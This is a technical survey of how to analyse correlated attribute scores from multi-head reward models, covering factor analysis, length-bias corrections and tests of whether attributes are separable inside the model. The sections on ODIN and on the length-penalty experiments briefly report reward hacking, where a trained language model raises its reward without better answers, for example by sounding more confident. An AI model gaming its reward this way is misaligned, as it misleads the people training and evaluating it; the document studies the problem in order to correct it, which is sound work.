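$$R \approx \Lambda \Lambda^\top + \Psi$$

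where $\Lambda$ contains the loadings of the heads on the factors and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of variances specific to each head. With a single factor, this is the equation $s_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$ from the first section. One way to fit it is principal axis factoring, which replaces the ones on the diagonal of $R$ with estimates of how much variance each score shares with the others, extracts the factors, updates the estimates and repeats until they settle. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) chose this method to analyse language models' scores on many tasks, because principal components mix shared variance with variance unique to one task. In its comparison, principal axis factoring also gave more stable and interpretable results.

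The two methods can give different results for the same scores. Suppose five attributes all correlate with each other at 0.47. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.47 = 2.88, which is 58 percent of the total of 5, and the other four are 0.53 each. Factor analysis gives one factor on which every attribute has a loading of $\sqrt{0.47} = 0.69$, so the factor explains 47 percent of the variance of the individual scores. But it explains 82 percent of the variance of their average, because the specific parts partly cancel out in the average.

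### When correlations below 0.47 do not mean independence

*Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Similar, a reward model that scores each step an AI agent takes on websites, phones and desktop computers. Like ArmoRM, it has one linear head per attribute and a gating network. Its five attributes are helpfulness, odds of success, efficiency, task relevance and coherence. The researchers found that the Pearson correlations among the five were all below 0.47 and concluded that the attributes are independent.

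That conclusion does not follow from an upper limit of 0.47. If every correlation were just under that limit, the first component would explain nearly 58 percent of the variance, as in the illustration, but if every correlation were 0.1, it would explain 28 percent. Independent attributes would have correlations near zero.

Three of the attributes cannot be independent because the researchers compute them from the same simulations of several ways the agent might continue from each step. Odds of success is the fraction of these runs that reach the right answer, and the sign of the helpfulness score depends on whether any run does. All steps with zero odds of success therefore have the same helpfulness sign.

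The other two attributes, task relevance and coherence, are yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o. The correlation between two such labels can be low just because one is "yes" more often than the other. Suppose 95 percent of steps are coherent and 80 percent are relevant. These figures are made up, although Miao and colleagues do describe agents' actions as usually coherent. Even if every relevant step were coherent, which is the strongest agreement these percentages allow, the correlation would be only 0.46.

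Miao and colleagues have better evidence that the attributes differ. In Android World, a test environment for phone agents, an agent succeeded on 30.4 percent of tasks without guidance from Similar, 32.5 percent with guidance from its helpfulness score alone, and 35.4 percent with all five scores. Leaving out any one attribute lowered the success rate, although leaving out coherence lowered it by only 0.3 points.

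*WebNovelBench* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It calls its eight scores for the quality of web novels "complementary rather than redundant", although their first component explains over 75 percent of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 if the scores are standardised. The scores may be complementary, but a large first component is not evidence for that. To support the claim, the remaining variance would have to predict something that the first component does not.

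### Groups of attributes and the bifactor model

A first component can also be large when there is no general factor at all. Take four attributes in two blocks. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, as the HelpSteer2 ratings do. Verbosity and complexity correlate at 0.6, an assumed figure, and attributes from different blocks do not correlate:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.943 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.943 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

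Each block contributes two eigenvalues, 1 plus its correlation and 1 minus its correlation, so the four are 1.94, 1.60, 0.40 and 0.06. The first component explains 49 percent of the variance, but it is not a general factor, because a general factor has to load on every head and verbosity and complexity have a weight of zero in this component. The second component is nearly as large, so there are two factors. The loadings therefore matter as much as the percentage of variance explained.

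Real attributes are likely to fall between these extremes, with some overall quality and some groups that share more. The bifactor model describes this case. Every score depends on one general factor $g$ and on one factor $u$ for its group:

$$s_i = \lambda_i\, g + \gamma_i\, u_{b(i)} + e_i$$

Here $b(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to, $\gamma_i$ is its loading on that group's factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated with each other. Two heads from different groups correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, and two from the same group at $\lambda_i\lambda_j + \gamma_i\gamma_j$. A useful summary is the share of the variance of the summed scores that comes from the general factor, which psychologists call omega hierarchical:

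$$\omega_H = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i s_i\right)}$$

Suppose each score in one of the two blocks above also correlated at 0.2 with each score in the other. If every head has the same loading on the general factor, that factor explains 20 percent of the variance in each score. The group factors explain another 74 percent of the variance in helpfulness and correctness, and another 40 percent in verbosity and complexity. The first principal component now explains 55 percent of the total variance and correlates with verbosity at 0.58, although verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.2.

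| Illustration | First component's share | Second eigenvalue | Share of the summed scores due to a general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes, all correlating at 0.47 | 58% | 0.53 | 82% |
| Two blocks, uncorrelated | 49% | 1.60 | 0% |
| Two blocks, correlating at 0.2 | 55% | 1.34 | 37% |

The first component's share of the variance is nearly the same in all three cases, although a general factor accounts for anywhere from none to most of the variance. The share also depends on the number of heads. If all heads correlate at 0.47, it is 58 percent with five heads and 50 percent with 19, so the figure for ArmoRM is not comparable with that for a five-head model.

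Two heads per group are too few to fit a bifactor model without assuming equal loadings. ArmoRM has three sets of five heads, which is enough for three groups. However, heads from one dataset also share its raters and rating scale, so a group factor may reflect the dataset rather than a kind of quality. ArmoRM allows a test of this because it has helpfulness heads from both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. If the UltraFeedback helpfulness head correlates more closely with UltraFeedback honesty than with HelpSteer helpfulness, the dataset affects the correlations more than the attribute does.

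The choice of heads also affects what the general factor means. ArmoRM's heads for overall judgements will strengthen any general factor, as will its two pairs of heads that share a name and measure nearly the same thing. Repeating the analysis without the overall heads, and with only one head from each pair, shows how much the factor depends on the heads left out. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), a study of performance ratings on 28 attributes, similarly found that its general factor reflected the notion of quality built into the rating system rather than a neutral average of the attributes.

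### Comparing the result with random data

Even unrelated scores give a first eigenvalue above 1, because chance correlations in a finite sample are never exactly zero. With 19 unrelated heads, the first eigenvalue would be about 1.6 for 200 responses and about 1.1 for 10,000. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for this. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the components of the real data whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, usually the average or 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues.

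*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) shows why it is worth testing for further components even when one dominates. In that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 10,045 work tasks on eight aspects of how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The first component explained 69 percent of the variance and the second 13 percent. The second had an eigenvalue of about 1.06, barely more than the variance of a single score, but parallel analysis with 1,000 simulations kept both. The second component was almost entirely about access to tools, so a large general factor and a distinct attribute can exist in the same set of scores. *Beyond Unidimensionality* kept four components, although its first had an eigenvalue of 11.37 out of 28.

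For reward scores, the random data must go through the same steps as the real data. A simple method is to shuffle each head's scores separately among the responses to the same prompt, then centre and correlate them as before. Shuffling breaks the links between heads but keeps each head's own distribution. This method also accounts for the loss of independent comparisons caused by centring. When a prompt has two responses, their centred scores are equal and opposite, so 1,000 prompts provide 1,000 independent comparisons rather than 2,000.

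Parallel analysis can miss a small group of heads when the general factor is strong. For example, four heads might form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.8 across pairs. The eigenvalues are then 3.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Only the first exceeds its random counterpart, so parallel analysis keeps one component even though the pairs are real. The analyst can catch this by fitting a single factor and comparing the correlations it predicts with the observed ones. Here the observed correlations would be higher than predicted within pairs and lower across them. With a very large sample, parallel analysis can also keep components too small to matter.

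A bootstrap shows how stable the factor is. The analyst resamples the prompts with replacement a few hundred times, keeping all the responses to each prompt together, and repeats the analysis on each resample. If the loadings vary a lot across resamples, the factor depends on a handful of prompts.

### Why the analysis should be repeated for each type of prompt

A single correlation matrix over all prompts can hide correlations that have opposite signs on different kinds of prompts. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, the answer that does what the user wants is unsafe, so the helpfulness and safety scores may correlate negatively on such prompts and positively on ordinary chat. If the correlation were 0.5 on one half of the responses and −0.5 on the other, with similar variances, the combined correlation would be about zero and the two attributes would look unrelated. Whether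 the sign reverses depends on the training ratings. If raters see a polite refusal as the most helpful answer, the helpfulness head will learn to agree with the safety head.

RewardBench's categories, which include chat, safety and reasoning, are a convenient way to divide the prompts, although the responses should be new ones. To compare the general factor in two categories, an analyst can compute the congruence of its loadings $a_i$ in one and $b_i$ in the other:

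$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \; \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Researchers usually treat two factors as the same if the congruence between their loadings is at least 0.95. For example, if three quality heads have loadings of 0.8 in both categories, but the safety head has a loading of 0.6 on chat prompts and −0.6 on safety prompts, the congruence is 0.68. A single overall score would then mean something different in each category. If the congruence is high but the first component explains much more of the variance in one category, the heads are harder to tell apart in that category.

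### What is known about trained models

No one seems to have published a full correlation matrix for ArmoRM, QRM or the HelpSteer2 models, which is the table needed to decide whether their scores reduce to one factor. Zhang and colleagues assume part of the answer in the theory behind their joint training method, namely that the combined attribute scores correlate positively with the preference score. A developer could test that assumption by adding the preference head's scores to the matrix.

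The closest thing to a published matrix is one part of it. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) used ArmoRM to score responses from a reference language model and reports how closely the scores for six attributes follow those for helpfulness. It gives the correlations in the original ratings alongside:

| Attribute | Source of ratings | Correlation with helpfulness in the ratings | Correlation with helpfulness in ArmoRM's scores |
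|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | UltraFeedback | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.26 | −0.07 |

These figures are for a length limit of 512, and with a limit of 2,048 the top four hardly change. ArmoRM's scores for the four quality attributes correlate more strongly with helpfulness than the ratings did. Annotator noise may be the reason, because a head predicts the part of a rating that depends on the response, without the random error that lowered the correlations in the ratings. With the annotator reliabilities from HelpSteer2, noise alone could explain the rise for both correctness and coherence. The backbone's earlier preference training could also have contributed. A mix of strong and weak models cannot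 be the reason, since the responses come from one language model.

The column limits the possible values of some of the missing correlations. If correctness and coherence correlate with helpfulness at 0.98 and 0.91 on the same responses, they must correlate with each other at between 0.82 and 0.97. The first component of these three heads then explains at least 93 percent of their variance, so ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads give nearly the same score for these responses. Honesty can differ more, since its correlation of 0.87 with helpfulness leaves about a quarter of its variance unexplained.

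Complexity and verbosity are clearly not part of that group. Whether they form a second group depends on their correlation with each other, which the column does not constrain. The published figures also omit the safety and code heads. The weights of ArmoRM and QRM are public, so anyone could compute the missing correlations with one scoring run per model. However, the two models share a backbone and most of their training data, so similar matrices from both would be little more evidence than a matrix from one.

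The published figures for verbosity also seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues write that most of ArmoRM's scores are highly correlated with verbosity, which is why they added the correction, but *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports a slightly negative correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. The difference may come from which responses were scored. UltraFeedback's responses come from many language models, and if the stronger models also write longer answers, verbosity will rise with every quality score. That correlation can disappear among responses from a single model.

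## How much of the shared factor is response length

Longer answers could raise all of a reward model's scores, which would look like a general quality factor. ArmoRM may have this problem. Wang and colleagues report that most of its scores correlate highly with verbosity, although human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness hardly correlate in HelpSteer2.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different datasets. ArmoRM's verbosity head was trained on the original HelpSteer ratings, where verbosity and helpfulness correlate at 0.26 rather than 0.06. But a correlation of 0.26 is still too low to explain the high correlation between the scores.

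### Possible reasons for the difference

One possible reason is that GPT-4, which rated the UltraFeedback examples, gave longer answers higher marks. ArmoRM's training data included about 240,000 of these examples but only 35,000 from HelpSteer. A developer could test this by comparing how strongly the scores from ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads, one trained on each dataset, correlate with length on the same responses.

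The backbone's earlier preference training could also be the cause. People often choose the longer of two responses, so a backbone that has learned to predict their choices will have features that vary with length, and the heads can learn to use those features. To test this, a developer could fit the same 19 heads to a Llama-3 8B model without preference training.

The choice of responses also matters. As the previous section showed, ArmoRM's helpfulness and verbosity scores correlate at −0.07 when one language model wrote all the responses. This is the only published evidence on any of the three explanations, and it is indirect because nobody seems to have computed the same correlation on UltraFeedback. Computing it there both over all responses and separately for each language model that wrote them would show how much mixing models contributes.

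### How ArmoRM removes verbosity

ArmoRM's final score is a weighted sum of its heads, and the weights cannot be negative. If every head rises with verbosity, then so does every possible weighted sum. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each head before combining them. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score $v$ from the head's score $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i v$$

They choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with $v$ on a reference set of responses. For the Pearson correlation, this means zero covariance:

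$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i v,\; v) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, v) - \lambda_i \mathrm{Var}(v) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

This $\lambda_i$ is the slope of the line that best predicts the head's score from verbosity, and the corrected score is the part of the score that the line does not predict.

The Spearman correlation, which Wang and colleagues used on UltraFeedback responses, has no such formula, but a simple search works. Increasing $\lambda_i$ changes the ranking only by moving more verbose responses below less verbose ones, so the rank correlation can only fall. The search stops when the correlation reaches zero.

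Putting the corrected scores into the weighted sum, with gating weights $g_i$, gives

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) v$$

The penalty on verbosity changes with the prompt because the gating weights do. Wang and colleagues do not report the values of $\lambda_i$ or how ArmoRM performs without the correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributes to the model's benchmark score.

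### How much of a correlation is left

Suppose two heads correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.6 with verbosity, and all three scores have variance 1. Then $\lambda$ is 0.6 for both heads. Removing verbosity lowers their covariance from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44 and the variance of each from 1 to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The correlation that remains, known as the partial correlation, is

$$r_{12 \cdot v} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1v}\, r_{2v}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1v}^2)(1 - r_{2v}^2)}} = \frac{0.44}{0.64} = 0.69$$

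Verbosity accounted for 45 percent of the covariance between the two heads, but the correlation fell only from 0.80 to 0.69 because the heads' own variance shrank as well. The effect depends strongly on how closely the heads follow verbosity:

| Correlation of each head with verbosity | Share of the heads' covariance that verbosity accounts for | Correlation between the heads after removal |
|---|---|---|
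| 0.2 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.44 |

The published correlations are enough to limit the effect in real data. If helpfulness correlates with another score at $a$ and with verbosity at $b$, and $a$ is positive and larger than $b$ in size, the correlation after removing verbosity is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 - b^2}{1 - b^2}}$$

This holds whatever the correlation between the other score and verbosity. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness would still correlate with correctness at 0.94 or more. In ArmoRM's scores for responses from one language model, helpfulness would still have a correlation of at least 0.98 with correctness, 0.91 with coherence and 0.87 with honesty. Verbosity therefore explains almost none of the factor these heads share on those responses. It could explain much more on responses from a mixture of models, such as those in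 UltraFeedback.

These limits cover only straight-line relationships, so they would miss a helpfulness score that rises and then falls with verbosity.

### What the subtraction takes away besides bias

Some answers are long because they are complete, and a regression on verbosity cannot separate useful detail from padding. Suppose a head's score is $r = q + 0.3v$, where $q$ is the true quality of the response and $0.3v$ is a bias towards long answers. If quality also rises with verbosity, with a slope of 0.3, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.6$ and the corrected score is $q - 0.3v$. The correction has replaced the bias towards long answers with an equal bias against them.

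Overcorrection also happens in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words on average, against 171). An older reward model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer over the wrong one when the correct answer was long.

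A correction that works on one set of responses can also fail on another. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.6$ is right for two heads on UltraFeedback, but that on a new set of responses the heads correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with verbosity. Subtracting $0.6v$ from both then raises their correlation to (0.8 + 0.36) / (1 + 0.36) = 0.85, which strengthens the shared factor that the correction was meant to reduce. Each corrected head also correlates with verbosity at −0.51.

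Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that a correction should be judged by the responses a language model produces after training on the corrected reward, because the correlation it removes is zero by construction on the data used to fit it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model whose score they reduced by 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

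This experiment used a single score and a penalty on token count, so it does not test ArmoRM's correction directly. But it shows that length and confidence can both raise a reward, and that training may exploit confidence more once length no longer raises it. If several of a model's heads also respond to confidence, part of the correlation that remains after removing length will not reflect quality either.

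### ODIN, an early model with a separate length head

ArmoRM corrects its scores after training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead separated length from quality during training. They added two linear heads to one backbone and trained the sum of the two scores on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. An extra loss pushed the length head's score towards a high correlation with the number of tokens in the response and the quality head's score towards none:

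$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{tokens})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{tokens})$$

Another term, $|w_Q^\top w_L|$, pushed the two heads' weight vectors towards being perpendicular. The researchers then discarded the length head and used only the quality score to train the language model.

ODIN was trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written and human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the two put pairs of responses in the same order) was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN. Accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

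ODIN's quality head still favoured longer responses. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs. ODIN matched their preference in 82.4 percent of those pairs, but in only 45.4 percent of the pairs where they preferred the shorter response. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer response higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model.

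ODIN could probably reach a near-zero correlation because Chen and colleagues computed it over responses to many different prompts, while accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues similarly argue that a length correction that removes a correlation across all prompts may not remove the preference for length when choosing among answers to one prompt. ArmoRM's correction also sets one correlation to zero over a whole reference set.

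Chen and colleagues evaluated ODIN mainly by training language models with it and having GPT-4 compare these models' responses with the starting model's. At the same average length, models trained with ODIN did better than models trained with an ordinary reward model. ODIN also did better than simple length penalties. Chen and colleagues note that the covariance between reward and length keeps shifting during reinforcement learning as the language model changes what it writes, so no fixed penalty can be right throughout.

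Zhang and colleagues got worse results from ODIN in 2025, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They built ODIN on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The quality score rose modestly when they used ODIN to pick the best of up to 405 responses, but it fell when they trained a language model against ODIN by reinforcement learning. They conclude that correcting for length alone is not enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model raises its reward without writing better responses.

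The stand-in for true quality was trained on preference data, so it may score long answers too high and the shorter ones that ODIN encourages too low. The result is still consistent with the confidence experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, and both suggest that length is only one of several features that can raise a reward without raising quality.

### Correcting for several features

Later methods treat length as one bias among several. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a training loss for length and another for sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Each loss reduces how much information the features contain about the bias it targets. Correcting length alone gave the lowest correlation between length and reward, but correcting both gave the best score on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models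 can tell substance from style.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, train a network that separates internal variables related to a known bias from those independent of it, then fit a reward model to the independent ones. They added a sycophancy bias to the training data and varied how common it was in the test data. Their model's worst-case accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. When they instead made positive reviews mention colour and negative reviews mention size, the worst-case accuracies were 0.60 and 0.31.

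Ng and colleagues did not test length, which would be a harder case. Their method keeps only variables that are independent of the bias, so if complete answers tend to be longer, correcting for length would also remove some of the information about completeness.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, handle seven features, including length, verbosity, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They train an encoder that gives each feature its own coordinate, using measurements such as word counts and rewrites that deliberately change one feature. For feature $a$, they find the direction $C_a$ in the reward model's features that varies with the coordinate, and edit the weights of the reward head:

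$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\, C_a$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new score has zero covariance with the coordinate on the responses used to find $C_a$. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each feature, choosing the strongest edit that loses no more than two points of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For each new dataset, the method then uses the responses and their scores, but not people's preferences, to pick which features to correct.

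| Accuracy, average of five reward models | Original | One correction | Up to four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, needs careful interpretation because people preferred the shorter response in every pair, and the longer one had at least as much formatting. Any penalty on length therefore raises accuracy. An accuracy of 50 percent is still only chance level.

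The training results are stronger evidence that the edits remove padding without lowering quality. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 274 to 331 words on average when it was trained with the original reward model, but to only 285 with the edited one. An independent judge model also rated the responses from the edited version slightly better (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). For a Llama model, the edit shortened responses from 318 words to 291 and left quality unchanged.

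For one reward model, the method ranked the sycophancy correction as most useful on RM-Bench and the length correction as most useful on Arena-StyleConflict. A general factor in attribute scores could likewise reflect length more on one kind of prompt and sycophancy more on another. But all these methods correct a single score, and none of the studies measured how much its correction changes the correlations among several attribute heads.

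### Extracting the factor with and without length

A developer can find out how much of the general factor is length by extracting it twice from the same responses, once from the scores centred within each prompt, as in the previous section, and once from those scores with length removed. To remove length, the developer counts the tokens in each response, centres the counts in the same way, regresses each head's scores on them, and keeps the residuals. Adding the square of the token count to the regression allows for scores that fall when an answer is either too short or too long.

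Token count is a better measure of response length than ArmoRM's verbosity head. The verbosity head uses the same features as the other heads, so its score may partly reflect overall quality, and subtracting it would then remove that quality too. Repeating the analysis with the verbosity head shows whether the choice of measure matters. A developer can also add other easily counted surface features to the regression, such as the numbers of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses.

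Suppose the five heads in the earlier illustration, which all correlate with one another at 0.47, also each correlate with length at 0.5. Controlling for length lowers the correlations between heads to (0.47 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.29. The first component's share of the variance falls from 58 to 43 percent, and the general factor's share of the summed scores from 82 to 67 percent. In this case, length accounts for a substantial part of the general factor, but most of the factor remains without it.

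A large fall would still not prove that the heads reward length itself, since better answers may tend to be longer. Rewriting the responses can separate the two explanations, as in the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues. The developer has a language model lengthen correct answers without adding substance, then records how much each head's score changes. If most heads' scores rise, length is directly raising the shared factor. If the scores hardly change, the heads were probably responding to something else that longer answers tend to have, such as completeness.

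## Whether the attributes are separable inside the model

If two scores still rise together after a developer removes the effect of length, their heads may respond to the same thing or to different things that happen to occur together in the responses. To tell which, the developer has to examine the model's features and the weights that turn them into scores. Two attributes are separable if the developer can read or change the model's representation of one independently of the other's score.

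### Why the angle between two heads settles little

The simplest way to compare two attribute heads is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for heads that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular heads. As the first section noted, the covariance of their scores is $w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Heads with a cosine near 0 can therefore still produce correlated scores, so a low cosine doesn't prove that they measure different things.

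Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1, and its heads are $w_1 = (1, 1)$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)$. The heads are perpendicular. The covariance of their scores is 100 − 1 = 99 and the variance of each is 100 + 1 = 101, so the scores correlate at 99/101 = 0.98. Both heads give the first feature the same weight, and that feature varies so much that their disagreement about the second hardly matters. Other combinations give other results:

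| Heads | Cosine between heads | Variances of the two features | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 100 and 1 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 1 and 100 | −0.98 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 1 and 100 | 0 |

The cosine between two heads' weights equals the correlation between their scores only if the features vary equally in every direction. A reward model's features probably don't, because preference training spreads responses out along a single line. Ordinary linear regression, which Wang and colleagues used for ArmoRM, can also make the cosine artificially low. It determines a head's weights poorly in directions where the features barely vary, because those weights have almost no effect on the scores. Two heads can therefore have a low cosine even when they give nearly the same scores. In their theory of joint training, Zhang and colleagues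 state their assumptions about the heads as covariances, not angles.

If a developer rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, the cosine of the angle between two attributes' weight vectors equals the correlation between their scores, so it gives no information beyond the correlation matrix.

The example also shows that separability is a matter of degree. Moving the features along (1, 1) raises the first score and leaves the second unchanged, so the two attributes are mathematically separable. But raising the first score by one standard deviation this way requires adding about 5 to each feature. That is half a standard deviation of the first feature but five standard deviations of the second, and hardly any real response would have such features.

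### Tests of separability, from weakest to strongest

**Cosines of the heads.** This test needs only the model's weights. In the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two random vectors have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95 percent of the time. The library *reward-lens* classes any cosine between −0.2 and 0.2 as orthogonal, although 0.2 is about 13 standard deviations from zero for random vectors. Because of the problem with $\Sigma$, the test is useful mainly for spotting near-duplicate heads.

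**Attribute directions.** A developer collects pairs of responses in which one is higher on attribute $b$, subtracts the features of the lower response from those of the higher one, and averages the differences. The result is a direction $d_b$, which describes how the features change when the attribute does. Moving the features by $\alpha$ along it changes the score of head $a$ by

$$\Delta s_a = \alpha\, w_a^\top d_b$$

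The attributes are separable along these directions if moving along each direction changes its own head's score and leaves the others nearly unchanged. The directions do not have to be perpendicular. For example, take the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71, and the heads (1, −1) and (0, 1). Moving along (1, 0) changes only the first score, and moving along (1, 1) changes only the second. The cosine between two attribute directions therefore cannot show on its own that the attributes are inseparable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes that a developer can change two features independently only if their directions are perpendicular, and cites language models that refuse fewer harmful requests after researchers steer them towards positive sentiment. The example above shows that this condition is too strict for heads and directions.

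A direction also picks up any other quality that consistently differs between the responses in its pairs. If the more honest response in each pair is usually better written too, the honesty direction will include good writing. Directions for other attributes will include it too if their pairs have the same problem.

**Probes on controlled pairs.** A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts an attribute from the features. The developer trains it on ordinary responses and tests it on pairs that differ in only one attribute. If an honesty probe's output changes when only the verbosity changes, the probe isn't measuring honesty alone. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) creates such pairs by having a language model write verbose and concise versions of one text, or confident and unconfident versions. The model is told to keep every original idea in the verbose version, but also to add examples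 and background. A helpfulness head that prefers the verbose version may therefore be responding to the added content.

The attribute heads should go through the same test, because comparing them with new probes can show whether a failure comes from the head or the backbone. If the honesty head reacts to verbosity but a new probe on the same features does not, the features separate the two attributes and the head mixes them. If every probe reacts to both, the features probably don't separate them.

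**Interventions.** The strongest test changes one attribute's direction at a middle layer, runs the remaining layers and records every head's score. The change should come at a middle layer because at the last one the result is just the product $w_a^\top d_b$. The developer first needs to check that the intervention changes the score for its own attribute. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), researchers removed the direction for morality from language models to see whether ratings of other attributes changed. They first confirmed that the removal affected moral ratings, whose correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in Qwen2.5 7B. Repeating the intervention with random directions of equal length gives a baseline for the effects on the other heads.

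Each side effect should be reported with its sign, because opposite effects cancel out in an average. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steers language models on one behaviour and measures how others change. On one model, two methods that made answers more moral reduced one kind of hallucination but increased both bias and another kind of hallucination.

### Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM

Mohammed Suhail B. Nadaf introduced the *reward-lens* library in an April 2026 preprint and used it to compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size with a single head. Nadaf ran about 695 RewardBench pairs through each model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

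| Measure | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between the four attribute directions | 0.53 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| Overlap between attributes in the ten most important components | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Depth at which half of the final preference has formed | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Highest alignment of any concept with the reward direction | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The overlap row measures how many of the same components contribute most to two attributes' scores. A model's final features are the sum of the outputs of its embedding layer, 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward blocks. Projecting each output onto the reward direction, which is the head's weight vector, gives that component's contribution to the score. Nadaf listed the ten largest contributors for each attribute. To compare two lists, Nadaf divided the number of components on both by the number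 on at least one. An overlap of 0.82 means that two lists share nine components, and 0.43 means that they share six.

To measure depth, he applied the reward head to the features after each layer and found where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size. A depth of 0.90 means this happened nine-tenths of the way through the model. The last row gives the cosine between the reward direction and the directions for six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging.

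Skywork-Reward's results suggest one factor. Its four attribute directions are similar, nearly the same components contribute to all four, and the preference forms at almost the same late point for each. Nadaf sees this as consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output. ArmoRM's attributes share fewer components, and the depth at which the preference forms varies more, both between attributes and between pairs. He explains this by ArmoRM's many heads and its gating network. But the cosines between ArmoRM's attribute directions are also all positive, and the highest is 0.95, so these figures do not rule out a strong common factor.

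### How far the comparison can be trusted

Skywork-Reward's overlap was bound to be high because the model has a single head, so the analysis projects every component onto the same vector whichever attribute the pairs are about. On each of the three attributes with 200 pairs, the last feed-forward block was among the top ten components for at least 192 pairs.

For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the library's default reward direction, which is the average of the 19 heads, although ArmoRM itself never scores a response this way. The depths, overlaps and concept alignments therefore describe an average head and cannot show whether individual heads, such as honesty and helpfulness, differ.

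ArmoRM's depths may also be noisy. Its depth is earliest and most variable (0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.34) on correctness pairs, where the gap between preferred and rejected responses is smallest (0.02). When the final gap is that small, random variation in an early layer can easily reach half of it.

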